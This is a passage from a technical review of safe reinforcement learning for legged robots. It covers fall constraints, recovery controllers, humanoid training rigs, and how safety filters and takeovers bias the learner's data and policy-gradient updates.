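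All of these experiments took place in simulation. Eysenbach and colleagues note that some early failures are unavoidable because this critic, like Recovery RL's, must learn from failures. On a real robot, noisy sensors also make it harder to tell whether a reset has succeeded. The method counts every manual reset as equally bad, although breaking a glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They suggest giving each kind of reset its own cost. A Lagrangian learner could then limit these costs, but they did not test this.

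### A multiplier and a stand-up controller on a real robot

In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), Ha, Xu and colleagues combined a Lagrangian learner with a stand-up controller on a physical Minitaur, a four-legged robot that weighs about 7 kg. The robot learned to walk from scratch, without any simulated data. The multiplier was meant to make falls rarer, and a hand-designed controller stood the robot up after each fall.

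The constraint concerns the tilt of the robot's body. If $p$ is the pitch (forward or backward tilt) and $r$ the roll (sideways tilt), the safety margin is

$$f_s=\min\big(15^\circ-|p|,\;30^\circ-|r|\big).$$

The learner must keep the average margin at zero or above. A margin is more informative than a count of falls. The robot exceeds 15 degrees of pitch before it hits the ground, so the multiplier can start to rise without a fall. The margin is positive when the robot is upright, so the multiplier can also come down again, which it can't do with a zero budget for falls.

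However, the average lets time within the limit offset time beyond it. If the robot does not roll and spends half its time at a pitch of 5 degrees and half at 25 degrees, its margins are 10 and −10 degrees. They average zero, so the multiplier does not change, although the robot is tilted 10 degrees past the limit half the time.

The learner uses soft actor-critic with two critics. $Q$ estimates future reward, and $S$ estimates the future safety margin. At every control step, about 50 times a second, the robot acts and the algorithm updates

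- both critics, using stored data,
- the policy, to increase $Q+\lambda S$,
- the multiplier, $\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda-\alpha\,\overline{f_s}\big)$, where $\overline{f_s}$ is the average margin in a batch of stored data.

The stored data include steps from earlier policies. The multiplier can therefore keep rising for a while after the robot has stopped tipping over.

The robot also has to stay inside its training area, and a policy that only walks forward would take it outside within a few attempts. Ha and colleagues train a separate policy for each direction, with its own critics, data and multiplier. Before each attempt, a scheduler selects the policy whose direction points toward the center of the area. This works even early in training, because after 10 to 20 attempts a policy usually moves the robot at least a centimeter in the right direction.

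If the robot nears the boundary of the training area during an attempt, the system stops it. The critic's target still includes the reward the robot could have earned by continuing. Otherwise, the critic would treat the boundary like a fall, and the policy would learn to avoid a harmless place.

A low-pass filter with a cutoff of 5 Hz smooths the motor commands, which reduces motor wear from the jerky movements of random exploration. It cuts a 10 Hz vibration to less than half its amplitude. The filter doesn't adjust for the robot's balance, so it doesn't prevent falls.

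The robot learned to walk forward and backward on a flat area of 5 by 2 meters in about 1.5 hours. Two of three training runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two, both because the robot got stuck in a corner. An earlier system by Haarnoja and others needed hundreds of interventions to learn a single direction. At 50 steps a second, the roughly 120,000 training steps take 40 minutes, so more than half of the session went to resets and other interruptions.

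Learning took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on a doormat with crevices, and these surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets. Ha and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the smaller training areas. The reset counts exclude falls after which the robot stands up by itself, so a robot could fall 50 times without needing a manual reset.

The fall counts come from separate simulations, each repeated with five random seeds. With the Lagrangian method, the robot fell about 40 times before it could walk well, compared with over 100 times with soft actor-critic without a safety term. But soft actor-critic with a fixed penalty weight of 1 led to even fewer falls than the Lagrangian method, with similar reward. A weight of 100 made the robot's behavior so cautious that its reward was much lower.

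The multiplier helped here because it reached a reasonable weight without separate tuning runs, although a designer with a good simulator could first tune a fixed weight in simulation. Ha and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on the physical robot, so the hardware runs show that the whole system works but not how many falls the multiplier prevented.

The stand-up controller acts only after a fall, so the learner's data still include all of the robot's tilting. The multiplier therefore responds to the robot's actual behavior, as it would without the controller. A safeguard that acts before the fall keeps some of that tilting out of the data, which changes how the multiplier responds.

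### Taking over before the fall

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, use a recovery policy that takes control while the robot can still save itself. Their takeover depends on the state alone. For the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs 12.7 kg, the recovery policy takes over if

- the body is lower than 20 cm or higher than 30 cm,
- pitch or roll exceeds 0.26 radians, about 15 degrees,
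- the robot moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s, or
- it rolls faster than 0.5 radians per second.

The researchers first based these limits on the capture point, the place where a robot would have to step to come to a stop. They then adjusted the limits on the real robot while it acted at random, until the takeover reliably prevented falls.

In Yang and colleagues' method, the recovery policy keeps control until a simplified model predicts that the robot would stay within the limits for the next $w$ steps under the task policy. The model treats the robot as a single rigid body pushed by forces at its feet. If the task policy regained control as soon as the robot was back within the limits, the robot might leave them again at once, and control would switch back and forth.

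During learning, the algorithm stores the task policy's proposed action, as Recovery RL does, but subtracts 1 from the reward whenever the recovery policy was in control. This penalty teaches the task policy to avoid takeovers and is fixed, like those in USL and CBF-RL. Storing actions that the robot did not execute can distort learning, a problem that Daneshmand and colleagues study in simulated locomotion.

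The planning horizon $w$ had a large effect in simulation. The table shows results for a "catwalk" task, in which a robot has to walk with its left and right feet close together. One planning step is 0.016 seconds.

| Method | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Final reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No look-ahead ($w=0$) | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| $w=5$ | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| $w=10$ | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
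| $w=15$ | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| $w=20$ | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

A 0.32-second look-ahead reduced falls by almost two-thirds compared with no look-ahead, and lowered the reward only slightly. Tightening the takeover limits was less effective. The strictest limits, tested with $w=10$, reduced falls from 335 to 275 but cut the reward by more than half.

Even with these safeguards, the robot fell in 2.5 percent of training attempts in the catwalk task and 9.5 percent in a task that required pacing, a gait in which the legs on each side move together. The recovery policy uses a different gait, so the robot wobbled when that policy suddenly took over.

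Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm from an inaccurate model. They assume that the next state is $As+Ba$, where $A$ describes how the state changes by itself and $B$ the effect of the action, and that the robot has to follow a given safe path for $W$ steps. If the planner uses approximate matrices $\hat A$ and $\hat B$, its average deviation from the path exceeds that of a planner with perfect knowledge by at most

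$$2^{\frac{\alpha}{2}+1}\,G\,W\,\sigma_A^{\alpha}\Big(\tfrac{2}{\alpha+2}\,\sigma_B^{\alpha}\,a_{\max}^{\alpha}+\lVert s_1\rVert^{\alpha}\Big).$$

Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ measure the errors in the two matrices, $G$ and $\alpha$ describe how sensitive the dynamics are, $a_{\max}$ is the size of the largest action, and $s_1$ is the starting state. The limit grows in proportion to the number of steps and is zero if the model is exact.

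The bound is of little use for judging safety, because it concerns deviation from a path and not the number of falls. It also looks too optimistic as printed. Since $\sigma_A$ multiplies everything else, the bound is zero whenever $A$ is exact, however wrong $B$ is. It would be zero even for a planner whose model gave the actions no effect, which could not follow a path at all.

The hardware experiments used a simpler version of the method. Planning ahead took too much computation, so the researchers set $w=0$ and let each recovery last one second. They also replaced the learned recovery policy with a conventional model predictive controller, which worked better on the real robot. The experiments therefore support taking over early but did not test the model-based rule for handing control back.

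| Task on the real A1 | Data collection | Falls | Share of steps under recovery | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Efficient walking | 45 min | 0 | From 20% to almost 0% | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% in the first round, then declining | Feet 9 cm apart, 40.9% closer than normal |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 min | Fewer than 5 | From 82.5% to 67.5% | Up to four jumps in balance instead of two |

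In the efficient walking task, the task policy learned to walk with almost no help from the recovery controller. In the balancing task, for which Yang and colleagues report a doubling of jumping duration, the recovery controller still controlled the robot for two-thirds of the steps at the end, so the low number of falls there is mostly due to that controller. The task policy also had less freedom than Ha and colleagues' learner, because it chose only gait timing and foot placement. A conventional controller calculated the motor torques in every task.

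Recovery RL also had no falls in the first round of the catwalk task on the real robot, but its recovery policy was in control for 75.6 percent of the steps. Yang and colleagues had pretrained its critic in simulation on a policy designed to cause falls, so the critic rated too many situations as dangerous.

### From four legs to humanoids

Many later systems start with a policy pretrained in simulation, so the robot can already walk when training on hardware begins. *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021) describes a four-legged robot that continued learning on a lawn, a carpet, a doormat and memory foam. Its reset policy stood it up after every fall.

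Humanoids are harder to protect because they fall more easily. In *Robot Trains Robot*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) attached the shoulders of a small humanoid (56 cm, 3.4 kg) to a robot arm with four elastic ropes. The arm holds the humanoid up to prevent falls while it walks on a treadmill. If the humanoid leans too far or pulls hard on the ropes, the system stops the attempt, and the arm resets the humanoid by lifting it back to its starting position.

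The humanoid doubled its walking speed after 20 minutes of training on hardware. When the supporting arm stayed high throughout training, the reward rose quickly, but performance collapsed once the arm was lowered for the test, because the policy had learned to rely on the support. When the arm was low from the start, the humanoid often fell early on, which produced poor data. Lowering the arm gradually, by 2 cm over 50,000 steps, worked best, but Hu and colleagues had to design this schedule by hand. A full-size humanoid would also need an industrial arm or a crane.

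*Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk by confining random exploration to a learned simulation of the robot. The real robot, a Booster T1 humanoid, always executes the policy's average action. With 80 to 590 seconds of data from the real robot, an unstable walk became more upright and smoother.

If a measurement such as body tilt passes a limit, or a human operator sees danger, the motors switch to a damping mode that resists movement. The robot's standard walking controller then returns it to the start, and a standing controller puts it into position. The system still needs human supervision, and Huang and colleagues suggest recovery policies that take over automatically as future work.

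*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) instead limits what can change during training. Its four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, plans its movements with a learned model. Training on the real robot updates only the part that predicts the effects of actions and keeps the estimates of reward and long-term value from simulation unchanged. With about half an hour of data, the robot made much more progress on slippery slopes and foam, while methods that retrained the whole policy improved little or got worse.

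None of these three systems puts a Lagrange multiplier on falls. One likely reason is that pretraining removes most of the early falls that a multiplier would need in order to adjust. The multiplier would also have little time to settle, because there are only minutes of data from the real robot.

Stand-up controllers have advanced well beyond the hand-designed one for the Minitaur. *Learning Getting-Up Policies* (2025) presents policies that get a Unitree G1 humanoid up from its back or front, including on grass slopes. *HiFAR* (2025) reports a high success rate for a similar method in simulation and on a real robot. These controllers learned in simulation, like the G1 walking policies of CBF-RL, but they could serve as reset controllers for a humanoid that trains on hardware.

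The policy in *ReLoco* (2026) needs no separate stand-up controller, because it both walks and gets up. In a test on the Tiangong 3.0 humanoid, researchers kicked the standing robot 47 times. It kept its footing five times, and it fell and got up by itself 34 times. The other eight times, the robot's hardware protection was triggered immediately, so the policy could not try to stand it up. During training, a person would probably still have to help in such cases.

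## How do interventions bias the learner's data and policy updates?

Suppose a policy proposes a motor command of 0.8, the safeguard executes −0.3 instead, and the robot earns a reward of 1. The learner has to store this step under some action, but neither command is quite right, because the robot never executed 0.8 and the policy never proposed −0.3.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) distinguishes four ways of storing such a step. The table applies them to the example, with a penalty of 2 whenever the safeguard acts.

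| What the learner stores | Action and reward | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.8 earns 1 | Proposing 0.8 is fine here |
| Executed action | −0.3 earns 1 | Moving by −0.3 is fine here, and 0.8 remains unknown |
| Proposed action with penalty | 0.8 earns −1 | Proposing 0.8 is bad |
| Both | 0.8 earns −1, −0.3 earns 1 | −0.3 is better than 0.8 |

The first record is true only while the safeguard is in place. If someone later removes the safeguard, 0.8 might cause a crash, and the data contains no sign of that risk. The second record remains true even without the safeguard, but the policy can keep proposing 0.8 because no record covers that action.

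### Which option worked best in a benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested the options on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They ran three off-policy algorithms (TD3, soft actor-critic and DQN) and two versions of PPO ten times each. Both tasks have few state variables, so the researchers could compute in advance a set of states in which a safe action always exists.

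The study compared two safeguards that correct the policy's proposed actions. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or a backup controller's action. Projection picks the nearest safe action, like the barrier filters described earlier. A third method, masking, lets the policy choose only among safe actions, so the proposed action is already safe and the storage problem mostly disappears. None of the safeguarded learners had a violation during training, while learners without safeguards still had some after their performance leveled off.

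On the quadrotor, storing the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, under both replacement and projection. It also beat the average result of the learners without a safeguard. A constant penalty was enough. Storing the executed action, alone or together with the proposed action, helped with projection but hurt with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest this is because replacement usually changes the action more, so the policy would rarely have chosen the executed action.

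The averages obscure a large difference between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. On the pendulum, PPO with continuous actions still needed correction at 76 percent of steps after training on executed actions with projection, but at practically none after training on proposed actions. TD3, which is off-policy, needed practically no corrections in either case.

Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and training on executed actions only in off-policy learning. They caution that the penalty may need careful tuning on other tasks and could fail if the policy learns to avoid it without doing the task. Both of their tasks reward staying near a safe resting point, so safety and performance rarely conflict. A penalty might reduce performance more for a robot that has to work close to a safety limit.

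The choice of safeguard also affects which actions appear in the data. Suppose a policy's proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and only actions up to 0.2 are safe. About 73 percent of proposals exceed the limit, and projection changes each of these to 0.2. The learner then has plenty of data about the boundary and little about the actions well inside it. In the quadrotor tests, acting at the boundary also tended to leave fewer safe actions at the next step, so a few unsafe proposals in a row could leave almost no choice. Random replacement spreads the corrected actions over the whole safe range, which may be one reason it earned more reward on average than projection.

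### Off-policy learning: both records can be true

An off-policy critic learns from individual transitions, regardless of which policy produced them. Relabelling is consistent for such a critic because, in the filtered MDP, the record "0.8 earned 1" is a genuine sample of what happens when the policy proposes 0.8. The usual update moves the critic toward the target

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_\phi(s',a'),$$

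where $Q_\phi(s,a)$ is the value of *proposing* $a$ and $a'$ is the next proposal. No correction is necessary, even if the safeguard chooses its replacement at random. If it picks $\tilde a$ with probability $\pi_r(\tilde a\mid s)$, a rejected proposal leads to the next state with probability

$$P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{\tilde a}\pi_r(\tilde a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,\tilde a),$$

which is again a fixed rule for the learner to discover.

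If a recovery policy later improves and replaces 0.8 with −0.5 rather than −0.3, the old record of what happens when the learner proposes 0.8 is out of date. A record of the executed action stays valid, because −0.3 still has the same physical effect.

Training only on executed actions gives the critic no data about rejected proposals. If the critic overestimates the value of a rejected action, the policy keeps proposing it, the safeguard keeps blocking it, and nothing corrects the error. This probably explains why Recovery RL rarely completed its task without relabelling, since its task policy maximizes reward alone.

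Shithil and Liu's robot arm can still learn from executed transitions in SEVI. A plausible explanation is that a learner does not need relabelling if something other than the reward critic steers it away from rejected actions. A penalty on estimated risk does this. The safety critic assigns a high risk to 0.8, and the policy update lowers that action's probability even though the reward critic has never been trained on its result. Demonstrations can also help by starting the policy near actions that the safeguard accepts. This explanation is an inference, because the two systems differ in many other ways and their results do not isolate the effect of the storage rule.

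### On-policy learning: leaving out the recovery steps

An on-policy algorithm such as PPO is more sensitive to who chose the action, because it estimates how to change the policy from the policy's own choices. It uses the score, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which gives the change in the policy's parameters $\theta$ that would make action $a$ more likely. The algorithm multiplies each score by how good the result was and averages the products. For a Gaussian policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score with respect to the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.5, the score is 1.2 for the proposed action of 0.8 and −3.2 for the executed action of −0.3. After a good result, recording the proposed action would therefore raise the mean, while recording the executed action would lower it almost three times as far.

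Daneshmand and colleagues solve this problem for state-triggered takeover with SafeExplorer, a modified version of PPO. The task policy $\pi_\theta$ acts inside a safe region $\mathcal R$, and a fixed recovery policy $\pi_{\text{rec}}$ acts outside it. Under this mixed policy, an episode $\tau$ has the probability

$$p(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{s_t\in\mathcal R}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{s_t\notin\mathcal R}\pi_{\text{rec}}(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

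The proof of their theorem takes only a few lines:

1. The average return of the mixed policy, $J_{\text{mix}}$, is the sum of $p(\tau)\,G(\tau)$ over all possible episodes, where $G(\tau)$ is the episode's return.
2. Its gradient needs the derivative of $p(\tau)$ with respect to $\theta$, which equals $p(\tau)$ times the derivative of $\log p(\tau)$.
3. The logarithm turns the products into sums. Only the terms with $\pi_\theta$ depend on $\theta$, so the recovery policy and the robot's dynamics drop out.

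The result is

$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{mix}}=\mathbb E\Big[G(\tau)\sum_t m_t\,z_t\Big],$$

where $z_t$ is the score of the action at step $t$, and the mask $m_t$ is 1 inside the safe region and 0 outside it.

If the recovery policy controls 30 of an episode's 100 steps, the learner masks those steps and updates its policy using the score terms (the gradients of the actions' log-probabilities) from the other 70. The return still covers all 100 steps, so if a risky action by the learner leads to a long recovery, the resulting poor return counts against that action.

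The theorem covers any recovery policy that does not change with $\theta$, including a conventional controller. The complete algorithm is approximately unbiased, because it keeps PPO's usual shortcuts and divides by the number of unmasked steps, which varies from batch to batch. Daneshmand and colleagues estimate that this division adds a relative error of only about 0.01 to 0.1 percent.

### Why importance sampling fails

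The standard way to use another controller's data is importance sampling, which multiplies each step by the ratio

$$w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{rec}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Each action's weight is the ratio of its probability density under the task policy to its density under the recovery policy, so actions the task policy would choose more often get larger weights. But if the recovery policy always returns −0.3 in a given state, it has no probability density there, and the ratio is undefined. Many implementations cap large weights, but capping doesn't fix an undefined ratio.

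If the recovery policy has some randomness, the ratio can be computed, but the estimate is then biased for the mixed policy's return. The weighted recovery steps measure how the return would change if the task policy had control outside the safe region, but under the mixed policy its choices there have no effect.

The weights are also very uneven, because a recovery policy is supposed to act differently from the task policy. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, 1,000 recovery steps never carried more information than 5 equally weighted ones, and importance sampling increased gradient variance by a factor of up to 8 trillion. Daneshmand and colleagues also trained policies with weights capped at 10. Compared with masking, the reward was 40 percent lower on the four-legged Ant and 7 percent lower on a simulated Unitree Go1, with no clear difference on HalfCheetah.

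### Does storing the proposed action cause bias?

With a state trigger, Recovery RL's relabelling does not bias the basic policy gradient. This contradicts Daneshmand and colleagues, who say that the relabelling is sound for off-policy learning but biases an on-policy update.

For example, in a state outside the safe region, a policy might be equally likely to propose an action of 0.8 or 0.2. In both cases the recovery policy executes −0.3 instead, and the robot earns a reward of 1. If the learner stores the proposed actions, the scores are 1.2 and −1.2, which average to zero. If it stores the executed actions, the score is −3.2 both times, so the policy's mean moves toward −0.3 even though no proposal could have changed the outcome.

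The cancellation is general. Averaged over the policy's own proposals,

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=\int\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,da=\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. A discarded proposal has no influence on what happens next, so multiplying its score by the later return still gives zero on average. Crediting the proposed action therefore adds variance, while crediting the executed action adds bias. The appendix of the same paper uses this zero-mean property to justify ignoring rewards earned before an action, but does not apply it to discarded proposals.

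In PPO, the cancellation is exact only for the first update on fresh data, because the algorithm goes through each batch ten times and later updates start from a policy that has changed in response to the same random proposals. Masking is still the better choice under a state trigger, since it removes noise and has no drawback.

The experiments confirm that crediting the task policy with recovery actions is harmful. Daneshmand and colleagues removed the mask from two versions of their algorithm, so that PPO treated recovery actions as the task policy's own. On the Go1, the average reward fell from 4,641 to 193 in one version and from 5,049 to 86 in the other, and falls increased 82-fold and 164-fold. PPO compares the probability of each stored action before and after an update. Recovery actions are so improbable under the task policy that a tiny policy change can multiply their probability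 many times, and the training loss grew from about 0.001 to 10 million.

The paper also tests an "unmasked" variant, which trained normally and earned more reward than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and the Go1, but with 11 and 3.4 times as many falls. Its good reward does not show that bias is harmless, because in practice the variant probably excludes most recovery steps from the update, much as masking does. It pairs the recovery action with the probability of the *proposed* action, so the ratio in the PPO update is close to zero at recovery steps, and they have almost no effect on the policy.

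### When the proposed action triggers the takeover

In Recovery RL, SQRL and barrier filters, the proposed action determines whether the safeguard acts, a case the theorem excludes. Suppose the safeguard rejects a proposal of 0.8 and executes −0.3 instead, but accepts a proposal of 0.2, and both lead to a reward of 1. If the learner keeps both records, the rejected proposal's score of 1.2 and the accepted proposal's score of −1.2 cancel out. If it masks the rejected record, only −1.2 remains, and the update lowers the policy's mean even though neither proposal led to a higher reward.

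Subtracting the average return, as most algorithms do, removes the error in this example but not in general. Masking removes information about how the policy's choices affect the frequency of takeovers. If takeovers lead to worse results than average, the learner should propose fewer actions that trigger them, and it needs this information to do so. For an on-policy learner with an action trigger, the proposed action is therefore the right one to store, because it is the policy's own choice in the filtered MDP and the standard policy gradient applies without changes.

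### What the task policy would earn alone

SafeExplorer improves the return of the mixed policy, but a designer may also want to know how the task policy would do without help. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the two returns differ by at most

$$|J-J_{\text{mix}}|\le\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta .$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, and $\beta$ is the discounted share of time that the task policy would spend outside the safe region if it acted alone. Inside the region, the two policies act identically. Outside it, a single different action can change the discounted return by at most $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound adds up these differences over time.

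The same argument works for an action trigger if $\beta$ is redefined as the share of steps at which the task policy, running without the safeguard, would propose an action that the safeguard would reject. This extension follows from the proof but is not in the paper.

The bound is loose. With $r_{\max}=10$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the factor before $\beta$ is 200,000, so the bound is useful only if the policy would spend less than 1 percent of its time outside the region. The researchers couldn't observe $\beta$ during normal training, because the recovery policy always steps in, so they ran separate tests with it switched off. For Ant, $\beta$ was about 0.00024, which gives a bound of 48, and the measured gap was 9. For the Go1, $\beta$ was about 0.03, the bound was 6,400, and the measured gap was 585.

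That gap was 11 percent of the Go1's return. At the end of training, the recovery policy still controlled about 5 percent of the Go1's steps, but practically none of HalfCheetah's or Ant's. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore keep the recovery policy active after training.

### Valuing and imitating recoveries

PPO also needs a critic, which estimates the future return from each state. During a long recovery, an ordinary critic builds its estimates on other uncertain estimates. SafeExplorer instead calculates the value from what happened. The learner receives no reward while the recovery policy is in control. If a recovery takes $k$ steps and succeeds, the value at its start is

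$$V(s_t)=\gamma^k\,V(s_{t+k}).$$

If recovery fails, the value is $\gamma^{k-1}$ times the reward at the final step, which may include a penalty for falling. The formula is exact if the robot's dynamics and the recovery policy are deterministic and the value after re-entry is correct. With random disturbances, the formula gives an estimate from a single sample.

Suppose the value after re-entry is 100. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value at the start of recovery is 82 for a 20-step recovery, typical for the Go1, and 20 for a 159-step recovery, the average for Ant. Discounting therefore lowers the value of actions that lead to slow recoveries, even without an explicit penalty.

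The masked gradient does not teach the task policy what to do outside the safe region. SafeExplorer adds an imitation term for this purpose:

$$L_{\text{imit}}=-\frac{w}{N}\sum_{t:\,s_t\notin\mathcal R}\sigma_t\,\log\pi_\theta(a_t^{\text{rec}}\mid s_t).$$

$N$ is the number of recovery steps in the batch, $w=0.001$ is a fixed weight, and $\sigma_t$ is 1 if the recovery succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the robot executed −0.3 during a successful recovery, the task policy becomes slightly more likely to choose −0.3 in the same state. Unlike the biased update, this term uses the action as a demonstration, and its strength does not depend on a probability ratio that can become very large.

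SafeExplorer also enlarges the safe region as training progresses. At first the recovery policy takes over after small deviations from the upright pose, but later the task policy can deviate further before the recovery policy intervenes.

### Results in simulation

Daneshmand and colleagues trained each method ten times on each of the three simulated robots, for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on the Go1. The table shows the average number of falls over all of training and, for Ant, the final reward.

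| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Ant falls | Go1 falls | Ant reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 | 259 |
| Recovery RL port | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 | 76 |
| Port of Yang, Zhang and colleagues' method | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 | 70 |
| Constrained policy optimization (CPO) | 17 | 838 | 37,364 | 1,153 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 | 2,698 |

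SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of 255, 43 and 21 compared with PPO. On Ant, CPO had about as few falls as SafeExplorer but earned less than half the reward. On HalfCheetah, both constrained methods were as safe as SafeExplorer but earned rewards of about 2,750, compared with 3,855 for SafeExplorer. On the Go1, SafeExplorer had the fewest falls and the highest reward.

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which had no recovery policy, met their budget of 0.05 falls per episode on HalfCheetah but not on the harder robots. By the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian averaged 0.33 falls per episode on Ant and 0.38 on the Go1, while CPO averaged 0.10 on Ant and 0.96 on the Go1. PPO-Lagrangian used the same initial multiplier and step size as the slow baseline that Belouadah and colleagues measured, and the researchers did not tune these values for these robots. They also did not add a multiplier to SafeExplorer.

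The two ports are weaker baselines than the original methods. They use SafeExplorer's state trigger and recovery policy inside PPO and copy only the original rules for storing data. They omit Recovery RL's safety critic and off-policy learner, and the look-ahead of Yang, Zhang and colleagues. With a tuned trigger, the Recovery RL port reached a reward of 3,544 on HalfCheetah with 1,557 falls. The poor results are therefore weak evidence about Recovery RL itself. Bias is probably not their main cause, because relabelling does not bias the basic gradient here.

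The fall counts also leave out the training of the recovery policies, which caused 168 falls on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on the Go1. Including these falls shrinks the reduction compared with PPO to factors of 21, 2.0 and 2.8, respectively, for a single training run. The advantage grows if several runs reuse the same recovery policy, or if that policy is trained in a simulator, where falls do no damage.

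Adding the components one at a time shows how much each contributes. Each cell gives the reward, followed by the number of falls.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Masking only | 1,982 / 306 | 222 / 50,011 | 4,374 / 972 |
| Masking and calculated value | 3,870 / 73 | 174 / 35,481 | 4,473 / 926 |
| SafeExplorer, with imitation | 3,855 / 15 | 2,698 / 866 | 5,509 / 830 |

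On Ant, the unbiased gradient helped little without imitation. Recoveries often failed, and the task policy kept returning to states from which the recovery policy could not recover. The calculated value seems less important. In a separate set of ten runs per robot, masking and imitation without the calculated value gave a reward of 2,866 on Ant, with 662 falls. The calculated value's large benefit on HalfCheetah also shrank in that set, where combining it with masking earned only 2,608.

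Imitating failed recoveries as well as successful ones did not work. A softer variant, which weighted each recovery by how much it improved the estimated value, had 11,745 falls on Ant. Raising the imitation weight $w$ from 0.001 to 1 also cut Ant's reward to about a third.

No way of storing the data can compensate for a bad recovery policy. On a fourth simulated robot, Walker2D, Daneshmand and colleagues tested recovery policies on 200 states from which the robot would almost always have fallen. With a policy that saved it in 97 percent of these states, the robot fell 9,634 times during later training, compared with 37,954 times for PPO without a recovery policy. With policies that saved it in 72 and 58 percent of the states, it fell about 120,000 and 116,000 times, respectively. They recommend running such a test before any task training.

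### When different proposals have the same result

Even correctly stored data can contain too little information. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study what they call action aliasing, where a filter maps many unsafe proposed actions to the same safe action.

In the example from the section on barrier functions, the filter limits the robot's speed toward the wall to 0.2 m/s. Proposals of 0.3, 0.5 and 2 m/s are all reduced to 0.2 m/s, so they lead to the same next state and reward. If the best action is to back away, lowering the proposal from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s would bring the policy closer to that action, but the learner gets no signal to make this change.

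How this affects learning depends on where the filter sits. If it is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of the proposal, $Q_\phi(s,u)$. For a policy that returns a single action $u=\pi_\theta(s)$, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_u Q_\phi(s,u).$$

The true value is the same for all speeds above 0.2 m/s, so a perfect critic would have zero slope there. A neural network only approximates this and may have some slope near the boundary, where its training data also includes accepted proposals.

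The filter can instead be the last layer of the policy. The critic then learns the value of the executed action, and the update passes through the filter $\Phi$:

$$\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;\frac{\partial\Phi(s,u)}{\partial u}\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=\Phi(s,u)} .$$

The middle factor measures how the executed action changes with the proposal. For a robot that moves both toward the wall and along it, this factor is

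$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

whenever the filter is active. The update can still improve the motion along the wall, but the zeros erase all information about the motion toward it. Even a perfect critic that knows the robot should back away cannot pass this on to the policy.

Under mild assumptions, Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal values, so neither limits in principle what the robot can achieve. Their analysis covers basic policy gradient methods and assumes that the safe actions form a convex set, so there is only one nearest safe action. In their experiments, however, aliasing harmed learning more when the filter was a layer of the policy than when it was part of the environment. With a suitable remedy, the policy-layer version matched or outperformed the improved environment version across a range of tasks.

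Random exploration reduces the problem as long as some proposals are safe. With a mean of 0.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 27 percent of proposals are below the 0.2 m/s limit, and the learner can compare them with the rest. With a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 1 in 700 proposals is below the limit. A policy whose standard deviation shrinks too early can therefore get stuck proposing speeds above the limit.

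The usual remedy when the filter is part of the environment is a penalty proportional to the correction:

$$r'=r-w\,\lVert u_{\text{task}}-u_{\text{exec}}\rVert .$$

The penalty is now $0.3\,w$ for a proposal of 0.5 m/s and $0.2\,w$ for one of 0.4 m/s, which restores the slope. A constant penalty would be the same for both, so it helps only when the learner also sees accepted proposals. Markgraf and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Markgraf and Althoff in which proportional penalties often worked better than constant penalties or no penalty. A 2025 study by Bejarano and others confirmed this on a physical quadrotor.

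With a projection filter, penalizing interventions doesn't have to make the best behavior worse. If the filter would reduce a proposed 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s, a policy can propose 0.2 m/s and get the same result without a penalty. But a policy whose actions vary randomly has to aim slightly below 0.2 m/s to avoid penalties, so too large a penalty can keep the robot farther from the wall than necessary.

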